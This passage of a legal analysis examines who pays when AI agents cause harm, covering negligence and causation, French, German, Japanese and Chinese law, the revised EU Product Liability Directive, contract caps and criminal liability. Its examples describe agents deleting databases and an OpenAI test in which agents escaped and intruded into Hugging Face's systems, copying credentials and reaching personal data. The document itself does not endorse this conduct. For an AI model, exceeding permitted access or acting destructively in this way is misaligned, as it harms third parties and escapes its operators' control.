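Most criticism of this view concerns what victims can prove. An essay in Noema argues that American negligence law holds developers liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the plaintiff can show would have prevented the injury. On this account, a company that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability when someone gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, adds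 that the current rules obscure where AI problems originate and make victims less likely to receive any compensation.

The Noema essay overstates the importance of industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios even though hardly anyone in the trade carried them, so a court can find a whole industry careless. But the claimant then has to show what an unusual precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked, which takes expert witnesses and access to the developer's test results. That expense may be worthwhile for a $4 million loss, but not for a pair of flights booked for the wrong month.

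Logs are the most promising answer to the problem of proof. An agent's log records its instructions and which tools it used, in what order, so Yao would have courts use it to find where the agent left its authorised task. Herbosch thinks keeping logs is arguably already part of reasonable care, because a company without them will find it hard to show that it was diligent. The Taskforce expects English judges to draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty.

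Logs show what an agent did much more reliably than why it did it, but a claimant often doesn't need to know why. The engineering firm only has to show that a permission check would have stopped the deletion, whatever led the model to attempt it. The larger problem is that the logs belong to the defendants. A court can order the defendants to hand over the logs once a lawsuit is under way, but the firm has to work out whom to sue before then. The Singapore group also worried that expense, delay and trade secrecy could prevent anyone from establishing the full facts.

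The Taskforce also suggests simulations. Experts can run an agent a thousand times with a safeguard and a thousand times without it to see what difference the safeguard makes, which isn't possible with a doctor's treatment of a patient. The experts would need the same version of the model and a realistic copy of the systems the agent was working in, but the developer may have retired the model by the time of the trial.

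The result can be unfair even with good evidence. Suppose the missing safeguard would have cost $20,000 and cut the chance of deletion from 2% to 1.2%. It would have reduced expected losses by $32,000, so leaving it out was careless. But it would have prevented only 40% of deletions, so the firm that lost its records can't show that the safeguard would probably have saved them, and it recovers nothing. Every other victim of the same carelessness would recover nothing for the same reason.

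Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, would borrow a rule from medical cases. When a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery, some American courts award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it. Under this rule, the engineering firm would get 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million. Over many cases, the developer would pay for roughly the share of losses that its carelessness caused. But courts have mainly confined this "loss of chance" rule to medical malpractice, and in 2005 the House of Lords refused to adopt it for English medical claims.

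English judges have other ways to deal with the problem. In *Fairchild* (2002), employees had fallen ill after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have so far applied this only to personal injury, though the Taskforce notes that some lawyers would extend it. The Taskforce also sees no reason in principle why judges shouldn't relax the usual test when several companies' failures combined to cause a single loss.

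None of this does much to help people with small losses. The Singapore group suggested studying simpler dispute procedures, legal presumptions in the victim's favour and special rules for particular industries. Herbosch also favours making causation easier to prove, by extending the medical approach or by shifting the burden of proof to the developer or deployer. Judges could make some of these changes, but a general presumption or a new procedure would probably need a statute.

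Herbosch does not claim that today's rules are good enough. *Liability for AI Agents* favours strict liability for developers on economic grounds, except where the deployer made an informed choice to run the risk or the agent brings large public benefits that its developer can't charge for. In those cases Herbosch would spread part of the loss through insurance or subsidies. Judges could take American law some of the way there by treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect or by applying the alternative-design test more strictly, but they can't set up an insurance scheme.

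## Civil codes and the European product rules: less for the victim to prove

Herbosch suggested shifting part of the burden of proof in AI cases from the victim to the developer or deployer. Countries with civil codes have long done this for accidents involving machines and employees. The argument is that whoever runs a complicated system has the logs and the engineers, so if nobody can explain an accident, that party should bear the loss rather than a victim who had access to neither. The European Union has now extended this reasoning to software, but only for some kinds of harm.

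### France: things in one's keeping

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping. The drafters of 1804 probably meant these words only to introduce the rules on animals and collapsing buildings, but judges made them a separate rule once machines began to injure people. In *Jand'heur* (1930), a lorry overturned and injured a girl. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that a keeper cannot escape liability by proving they did nothing wrong. The keeper must show that an outside event, which they could neither foresee nor resist, caused the damage. Carelessness by the victim can reduce the award.

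If this rule covers AI agents, the engineering firm in the freight example would only have to prove that the agent deleted its records. But French law has not settled whether software counts as a thing. The code does not require a thing to be solid, and French courts have applied the article to smoke and steam. The justice ministry drafted a reform in 2017 that would have limited the rule to physical things, but it never became law. A robot would fall under the rule even if software does not.

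The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In *Franck* (1941), a thief had run over and killed a postman with a stolen car, and the court held that the owner was no longer its keeper. The freight company is the obvious candidate because it uses and directs its agent, but it can't see inside the model, and the developer can update the agent or switch it off overnight. French courts have sometimes split the role when control is divided like this. After some oxygen cylinders exploded during a delivery, the Cour de cassation ruled in 1956 that the carrier was not necessarily liable for a defect inside them. Later judges distinguished the keeper of a thing's behaviour, usually its user, from the keeper of its structure, usually its maker. They have mostly kept the distinction for things that can become dangerous by themselves, such as exploding bottles, and AI agents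 fit that description even better.

The firm could also sue under the ordinary fault rule in Articles 1240 and 1241. It would have to prove carelessness, but French law has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss. That bar is the main obstacle for such victims in England and the United States.

### Germany: protected rights and presumed fault

German law is stricter about which losses count. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, a careless person must pay for injuring someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. The list does not include purely financial loss. German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that held them, which helps a victim who owns the disk. The engineering firm kept its records in rented cloud storage, so it would have to persuade a judge that the data themselves deserve protection.

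Section 831 covers harm done by people who carry out tasks for someone else. If a clerk unlawfully damages a stranger's property on the job, the law presumes that the employer chose or supervised the clerk carelessly unless the employer proves otherwise. The clerk need not have been at fault. An AI agent is not a person, so the section does not cover it directly, but German judges could extend it by analogy more easily than English judges could extend vicarious liability, which requires someone else to be liable first. The freight company could still win by proving that it had picked a suitable agent and limited the agent's access.

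Makers of products face a similar presumption. In 1968, in a case about a farmer whose chickens died after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once the victim proves that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not careless, because only the manufacturer knows what happened in its factory. The same reasoning suits an AI developer, whose training and testing happen out of the victim's sight, though the victim still has to prove the defect.

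### Two German rulings on what an AI wrote

German courts ruled in 2026 on whether a company can disclaim responsibility for what its AI produces. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a cosmetic treatment company whose website chatbot answered questions and booked appointments. When someone asked whether the two doctors who ran the company were specialists in plastic surgery, the chatbot falsely said they were. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decision lay behind its answers.

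On 12 May, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected this. It regarded the chatbot as a technical tool over which the company had enough control, noting that the company had easily stopped the false answers once somebody complained. It did not matter that nobody could trace how the chatbot had arrived at them. The company was also responsible for the outside firm it had hired to build the chatbot.

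The ruling against Google followed on 28 May. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search links, and two publishing companies found that these summaries associated them with subscription scams. German law had long treated a search engine as an indirect participant in the content it links to, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, held that the summaries were Google's own statements.

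The judges gave several reasons. The summary answered the query in its own words and under its own headings. It also contained claims that none of the linked pages made, so the publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court rejected Google's argument that users know they should check the links, reasoning that the chance to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it.

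The publishers also had less to prove than usual. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and that customer reviews were not enough. The publishers lost on two claims. One was that they worked with a debt collector. The court thought this too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not proved it false. The other, that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a dubious way, appeared in neither summary.

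Both courts attributed the output to the company because it controlled the system, even though it had not known about or chosen the words. That reasoning should apply at least as well to actions, since a company can usually stop an agent from deleting files more reliably than it can stop a chatbot from making a false claim. It is less helpful when the developer and deployer are different firms. The Hamm court held the deployer responsible, but the Munich court emphasized who can change the algorithms, which would often make the developer responsible.

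Neither ruling awarded damages. The claimants wanted the false statements to stop, and German courts can order that without finding fault. A victim who wants compensation would normally still have to satisfy section 823. The rulings could also be overturned, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice and Google said it would appeal too (Security Management, 2026). But Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that courts in Hamburg and Frankfurt had reasoned in a similar way in 2025 under different statutes. The Frankfurt court dismissed the claim only because the summary was not false.

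### Japan and China

Japan's fault rule, Article 709 of its Civil Code, protects rights and "legally protected interests". That wording gives judges more room than the German list, and the engineering firm's records might well qualify. Article 715 makes employers liable for their employees unless they prove reasonable care, which they seldom manage, but it covers people rather than software. Under Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but the Act covers only manufactured or processed movable property. A delivery robot with faulty software is therefore a product and its manufacturer is liable, but an agent that exists only as software falls outside the Act. The AI statute that Japan passed in 2025 promotes research and use and contains no liability rules.

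China's Civil Code also starts from fault, in Article 1165, and imposes strict liability only where a statute provides for it. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so what a victim must prove depends largely on whether AI counts as a product. The Hangzhou Internet Court addressed this in a ruling that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a man wrong information about a university campus. When he objected, it insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the chatbot's provider for 9,999 yuan.

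The court ruled against him, holding that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company because an AI has no legal personality and the company had not authorised it to make promises. The court classified generative AI as a service, so the user had to prove fault, and found that the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. A later court could distinguish a case in which an agent deletes files, since this one involved a chatbot's answers and a user who could not show a real loss. Still, treating AI as a service means Chinese victims must again prove negligence, the opposite of what Europe has done.

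### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive made producers liable for defective goods whether or not they were careless, but it was unclear whether it covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, defines software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An agent sold earlier stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Free, open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

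The manufacturer is usually the developer, but a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the company that trained the underlying model.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, for example through a faulty update or the lack of a security patch. Most AI agents run on their developer's servers and so stay under its control.

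The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. First, if the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts may also require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log of 17,000 actions. Germany's chambers of commerce, in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), objected to the German version of these rules as a threat to fair proceedings.

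The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from the defect.
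- It can presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

If a personal assistant agent tidying its user's files gets into a relative's private cloud folder and deletes the family photographs, the relative could sue the developer for the cost of restoring them. If the agent had no check on whose files it was deleting, the relative could argue that the missing check was a defect, and the court would presume that the defect caused the deletion.

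The presumption helps the victim most when nobody knows whether the harm would have happened anyway. In the earlier negligence example, a missing safeguard would have prevented only 40% of deletions, so the victim recovered nothing. Under the directive, the developer would have to prove that the files would probably have disappeared anyway. But the developer may succeed if it can produce the 40% figure.

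The developer also has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could help AI companies, because it is often impossible to predict with current methods what a model will do. Governments may refuse or limit the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland, which has long refused it, will continue to do so, while Germany will allow it for most products.

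### The damage left out

Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. It also abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). It does not cover purely financial loss, and a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim. The relative can therefore claim for the lost photographs, but the engineering firm cannot claim for its $4 million of lost business records.

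A payment agent is even further outside the directive, since almost the only harm it can do is financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses that their AI agents cause. Under the directive, customers would still bear those losses.

Many governments are also late in writing the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and twelve without, including France. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, so at least four states have now finished, and probably more. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

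If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a victim there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind only governments. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where the wording allows. If that fails, the victim's best remaining option may be to sue the state for the delay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

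In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered many of these gaps for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The directive would have applied to any kind of damage that national law compensates, which in France includes financial loss.

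The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the withdrawal was also part of its drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

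Kokalari's reply does not help someone seeking compensation. The AI Act sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them. The Munich judges in the Google case noted that the Act gives victims only a right to complain to a regulator, alongside any claims they have under other laws. National fault rules therefore still govern financial loss, damage to businesses, injury to reputation and harm done by systems that nobody has sold.

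### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

European courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so a French lawsuit is at least conceivable, and it would be the strongest of the three claims. OpenAI developed the agents and ran the test, so there is no argument about which company was the keeper. OpenAI might argue that it lost control once the agents escaped, but the owner in *Franck* stopped being the keeper because a thief had taken control, and nobody took control of OpenAI's agents. The agents' own behaviour would hardly count as an outside event either. If a judge refused to treat software as a thing, Hugging Face could still sue for fault, helped by OpenAI's admission that it needed stronger protections. Hugging Face could claim for its staff's time and the cost of the forensic specialists, perhaps with a reduction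 for its own security weakness.

In Germany, Hugging Face would first have to identify a protected right. Copying credentials does not damage property, but German courts also protect an established business against direct interference. A break-in lasting two and a half days might qualify, though Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness. The hacking offences can also support a claim for damages, but they require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended this. Hugging Face might recover part of its costs under the rule that lets an owner get an order to stop an interference. The owner can also demand its removal, and neither remedy requires proof of fault. German courts have let landowners who cleared away a neighbour's invading tree roots recover the cost. Hugging Face could argue that rebuilding compromised servers is similar, although I know of no court that has accepted this for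 software.

Hugging Face would recover nothing under the revised directive, even if the intrusion had happened after 9 December. It is a company, its systems and data are for professional use, and at least one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The directive also excludes the employees of other organisations whose names, birth dates and addresses the agents reached. They are human beings, but the loss they suffered is one of privacy. They might have a stronger claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if it applies to OpenAI's test. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and to avoid liability, a company that has broken its rules must prove that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

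## Contract: the case for letting the parties allocate the loss

A business that loses money or records to an AI agent gets little help from tort law in England or the United States, and none from the revised European directive. Businesses routinely divide such losses among themselves by contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contract to remain the main way of allocating AI risk within supply chains, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). IMDA's group in Singapore also thought contracts were an effective and efficient way to allocate that risk.

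The economic argument is that the parties know the job, so they can find the cheapest way to deal with a risk and reflect it in the price. Suppose the freight company's agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting the company's own booking database, which would cost the company $300,000, an expected loss of $3,000 a year. The developer could prevent the deletion by adapting a safeguard to the company's systems for $2,000 a year. The company could instead buy a separate backup for $500 a year, which would cut the cost of a deletion to $30,000 and the expected loss to $300. The total would be $800 a year, so both sides gain if the company keeps the risk and pays less for the agent. Under a law that always made the developer pay for the loss, the company would have little reason to buy the backup, and the parties' combined costs would be $1,200 a year higher.

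Contracts can also contain remedies that no judge would invent. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods while its staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week.

### When an agent's words bind its deployer

Before a court can apply a contract, it may have to decide attribution, meaning whether something an agent said or agreed to counts as the deployer's own act.

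In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt to buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but another page of its website ruled this out. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part was accurate and another was not. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. Air Canada also relied on its conditions of carriage but did not produce the relevant part, so the tribunal never decided whether such terms could have defeated the claim.

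Sookman (2024) describes the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a German court in Hamm reached a similar result in 2026 when it held a cosmetic treatment company responsible for its chatbot's false claims. The Taskforce would look at whether a company adopted or authorised an AI's statement, or held it out as its own.

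A chatbot's promises are harder to attribute to a company than false information it gives. Moffatt won in tort because he had relied on a careless misstatement. The court in Hangzhou refused to enforce a chatbot's promise because the company had never authorised it. A customer can normally enforce a promise only if it was reasonable to think that the company meant it. In December 2023 a man got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He would probably have lost in court, because he knew the dealer didn't mean to sell at that price.

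A human sales representative who exceeds their authority usually doesn't bind the company, so if the law treated AI software as a legal agent, deployers could avoid being bound by showing that the AI had acted outside its instructions. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, however, the company is still bound if it made the representative look authorised. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American summary of agency law, thinks courts could apply this doctrine to AI agents even though they are tools and not legal agents. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, doubts that courts need it, because the user of a tool is responsible anyway and few customers think of a company's shopping bot as separate from the company. Mik's approach is simpler for the customer, who doesn't have to prove that the company made the AI look authorised.

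Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has enacted, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A traveller whose agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong month has therefore probably bought them. The Act lets people undo some of their own mistakes when they deal with a machine that gives them no chance to correct them, but that rule does not cover a mistake by the traveller's agent.

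It isn't always clear who is using an agent. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that the person who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the main federal hacking statute. An online shop may not know who is directing the agent it deals with. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the protocols agents use to communicate can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They have an interest in stressing this problem because they propose their own registry to fix it, but the problem is real when two agents make a deal unattended.

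### Deals that nobody meant to make

The leading case on automated mistakes is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, and this cut its trading software off from market prices. As a result, B2C2's trading program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

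Quoine argued that a contract is not binding when one side makes a mistake and the other knows it. The majority held that a program that only follows fixed rules has no knowledge of its own, so the court should ask what its programmer knew when writing it. B2C2's programmer did not know of any mistake, so Quoine lost. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have thought a gross error caused the trades.

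IMDA's group thought it an open question whether the majority's approach works for AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer considered. If no human had the agent's action in mind, the company that controls it could disclaim responsibility because the agent behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting approach avoids this problem but makes deals less certain, because judges would have to decide afterwards what was commercially reasonable.

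In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

Under an exception in Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a traveller's agent agrees to pay $9,000 for a room that normally costs $90, the hotel should know that something has gone wrong and cannot hold the traveller to the price. But if the agent books flights for the wrong month, the airline has no way to know about the mistake,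 and the traveller must pay.

*Quoine* might have ended differently under Article 8, since B2C2 should have known that nobody means to trade at 250 times the market rate. But the article does not specify when to assess the other party's knowledge. If two programs trade overnight, a judge still has to choose between what people knew when they set up the programs and what they would have thought had they been watching.

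No country appears to have adopted the Model Law so far. UNCITRAL's table of countries that have enacted its model laws had no column for this one as of 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026). UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in 171 jurisdictions, so adoption may just take time. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade also covers automated contracting, according to CILJ.

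In the meantime, businesses can write such rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses drafted for the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, though the Institute has not yet approved them. The basic clause makes each business bear the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can choose an exception for unexpected outcomes, which releases the business from the deal either automatically or only if it promptly notifies the other side.

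Who bears the loss depends largely on how the parties define "unexpected". The draft offers several definitions, including an action outside the purposes the contract allows and an action that departs from the user's own settings. The wrong-month flights are unexpected only under the second, because the contract allows the agent to book flights. An airline would be unwise to accept that definition, since it would pay for mistakes it could not detect.

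Consumers can't negotiate such clauses, so the European Commission wants to regulate their agents directly. Under the Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, consumers would choose when they first use a buying agent whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a set price, or none. If the agent's provider earns a commission on a purchase, it would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. Legal 500 notes that consumers would keep their legal rights even when the agent buys alone. Those rights usually include 14 days to cancel an online purchase, so the consumer could return the wrong shoes, but the right to cancel doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for fixed dates.

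### What vendors promise and exclude

Besides liability caps, vendors' contracts allocate losses through warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as its documentation describes. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims.

AI vendors offer few warranties and usually cap their liability. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 supplied its services "as is", excluded lost profits and lost data, and limited liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's business terms that year also capped liability at twelve months' fees. Both companies promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, but neither made a similar promise about damage done by an agent. In 2025 the contract-analysis firm TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors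 capped their own liability and only 38% capped the customer's. Ordinary software companies have long capped their liability too, but AI vendors do so for products that can do more damage.

Vendors also make users responsible for supervision. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required users to check output before relying on it, "including using human review as appropriate". That suits a chatbot, whose user reads an answer before acting on it, but an agent may delete files before its user sees any output. In a hypothetical that IMDA's group discussed, a personal assistant's terms warned that it might take unexpected actions and left users responsible for them. Some members noted that a user might then have to watch the agent constantly, which defeats the purpose of having one.

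### When an agent deletes its deployer's database

Suppose the freight company did not buy the backup, and its agent deletes the booking database. The company spends $60,000 re-creating records, loses $200,000 of business and pays its customers $40,000 in compensation. It had been paying the developer $2,000 a month.

The company first has to show that the developer broke a promise. It may not be able to if the developer supplied the agent "as is" and warned that it could make mistakes. Even if the developer had promised that the agent would ask before deleting anything, and it did not ask, terms like Anthropic's would exclude the lost business and probably the cost of the lost data. The developer would argue that they also exclude the payments to customers as an indirect loss. If the company won that argument, the cap would still limit the award to twelve months' fees, or $24,000. The company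 would bear at least $276,000 of the $300,000.

Suing for negligence instead would rarely help, because liability caps usually cover every claim connected with the agreement, and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between contracting parties. The company could seek compensation from its cloud host if the host had made deletion too easy, but the host probably has a cap as well. PocketOS had the same set of contracts when a coding agent deleted its database.

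There is a case for this outcome. The company could have reduced its loss to $30,000 by spending $500 on a backup, and it presumably paid less for the agent because the price did not include insurance against accidents. A large customer can also negotiate a higher cap for data loss. If the cap were five times the annual fee, the company could recover up to $120,000.

### Strangers and weaker parties

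The case for contract is weakest when the agent harms a stranger, who usually can't enforce the contract, as IMDA's group stressed. When the freight company's agent deletes the engineering firm's records, the contract between the freight company and the developer only determines which of them ends up paying any damages. If the freight company has agreed to indemnify the developer, it must reimburse any damages the developer owes the firm. That weakens the developer's reason to build a safer agent, unless the freight company is too poor to honour its promise. Since 1999, English law has allowed contracts to give outsiders enforceable rights, but commercial contracts commonly exclude them.

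Even between the parties, the bargain works only if both understand the risk. If the freight company believes the chance of deletion is 0.1% instead of 1%, it expects to lose only $300 a year. It then expects a backup to save only $270, so it won't spend $500 on one. The developer is much more likely to know the true figure, because it sees what the agent does for all its customers. But a cap gives the developer little reason to share it.

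A general warning does not solve this problem. Members of IMDA's group found it hard to identify which specific risks a vendor should disclose when an agent can do almost anything. They feared that every company in the chain would rely on disclaimers until end users, who are least able to understand or avoid the risk, bore the whole loss. JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers with the losses their agents cause suggests that this fear is realistic. Consumers could choose a vendor with better terms, but hardly anyone compares liability clauses before installing an assistant. Beyond the user's own contract, a disclaimer may also help a company argue that it owed no duty of care in tort.

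### Legal limits on unfair terms

English law gives judges some control over such clauses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a cap in its standard terms must be reasonable. Singapore has a similar statute. The closest English precedent involved faulty software that led St Albans council to overestimate its population and set its local tax too low. The council lost about £1.3 million, but the supplier, ICL, had capped its liability at £100,000. In 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable. The trial judge had taken into account that ICL was a much larger organisation with £50 million of insurance. In 2001, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the same court upheld a cap set at the price of the software because the two companies had negotiated on roughly equal terms.

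The freight company would argue that its case resembles the council's, since it had to accept the developer's standard terms. The developer would reply that the company could easily have kept a backup. The result is hard to predict. If Californian law governs the contract, the English Act usually doesn't apply, unless the developer chose that law mainly to avoid it.

Consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device or files must repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care would have prevented it. A term that excludes or limits this duty binds the consumer only if it is fair. Someone whose AI assistant wipes their photographs could use this rule, although the vendor might argue that an agent hosted on its servers is a service and so falls under different rules.

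EU law also treats consumers and businesses differently. A 1993 directive makes a standard term in a consumer contract ineffective if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The revised Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability under it by contract. Businesses rely mostly on national law, which varies a lot. German courts review standard terms between businesses fairly strictly. A vendor can't use them to limit liability for gross negligence, and if it breaches an essential duty, it must still pay for the typical, foreseeable damage. The courts strike out an invalid clause entirely instead of reducing it to an acceptable scope, so a developer with a badly drafted $24,000 cap could owe the whole $300,000. Vendors can reduce this risk by choosing another country's law or by genuinely negotiating the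 clause.

American courts mostly enforce the contracts that businesses make. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but the customer usually has to show both that the terms are extremely one-sided and that it had no real choice. Companies seldom succeed with this argument. California, where many AI developers are based, is stricter. Its Civil Code forbids people to exempt themselves from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law, and in April 2025 the state's Supreme Court held, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw*, that this also invalidates caps on damages for wilful injury. The freight company could therefore recover more than the $24,000 cap if it proved that the developer had harmed it deliberately, but probably not if the developer was only careless.

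## Criminal law: whose crime is an agent's act

A liability cap binds the customer who agreed to it, but not a prosecutor. A prosecutor also does not need a victim with a loss worth suing over. In cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the state may be the only party with a reason to act. The state can also get a search warrant before it knows whom to blame, whereas the engineering firm in the freight example had to pick a defendant before it could see any logs.

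Criminal law also threatens individuals with prison. A developer can budget for damages, and its insurer may pay them, but insurance can't cover a prison sentence. Prison may even deter people who are too poor to pay damages, such as a hobbyist running an agent from a laptop. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the moral case at a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that Ohm said readers of the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion could replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" and have something like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

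The main objections to criminal liability concern its severity. A conviction marks someone as a wrongdoer, so most legal systems reserve it for people who chose to do wrong, and nobody who ran the 2026 tests seems to have chosen a break-in. Fear of prison could also stop engineers from running the tests that reveal what a model can do. A company that expects prosecutors to read its technical reports also has a reason to disclose less in them, and Ohm could make that comparison partly because OpenAI had published a report on what its agents did.

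### The person who launched the agent

Suppose a dispatcher at the freight company tells the agent to clear out old files, and it deletes the engineering firm's records using a key it found. If the dispatcher wanted the records gone, the dispatcher is guilty and the agent is just a tool. A court that regarded the agent as more than a tool would reach the same result under the innocent-agent doctrine, which treats someone who sends a small child to steal, or has an unsuspecting courier deliver poison, as if they had done it themselves. But the doctrine requires a guilty person behind the innocent one, and a dispatcher who only wanted to free up storage space is not guilty of anything.

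Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, would apply a rule about accomplices to the people who program and use AI. Under this rule, which some American states follow, a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of others that foreseeably follow from it. The rule usually requires a first crime, however, and clearing out files or running a hacking test on your own systems isn't one. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule for England in 2016, holding that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is only evidence of intending it.

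Recklessness is easier to prove. It means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway, so a dispatcher who had twice seen the agent use other people's keys would probably be reckless. But recklessness is enough for only some crimes, mostly those involving death, injury or damage to physical property. The English offence of criminal damage covers deleted data only if the deletion physically impairs the computer.

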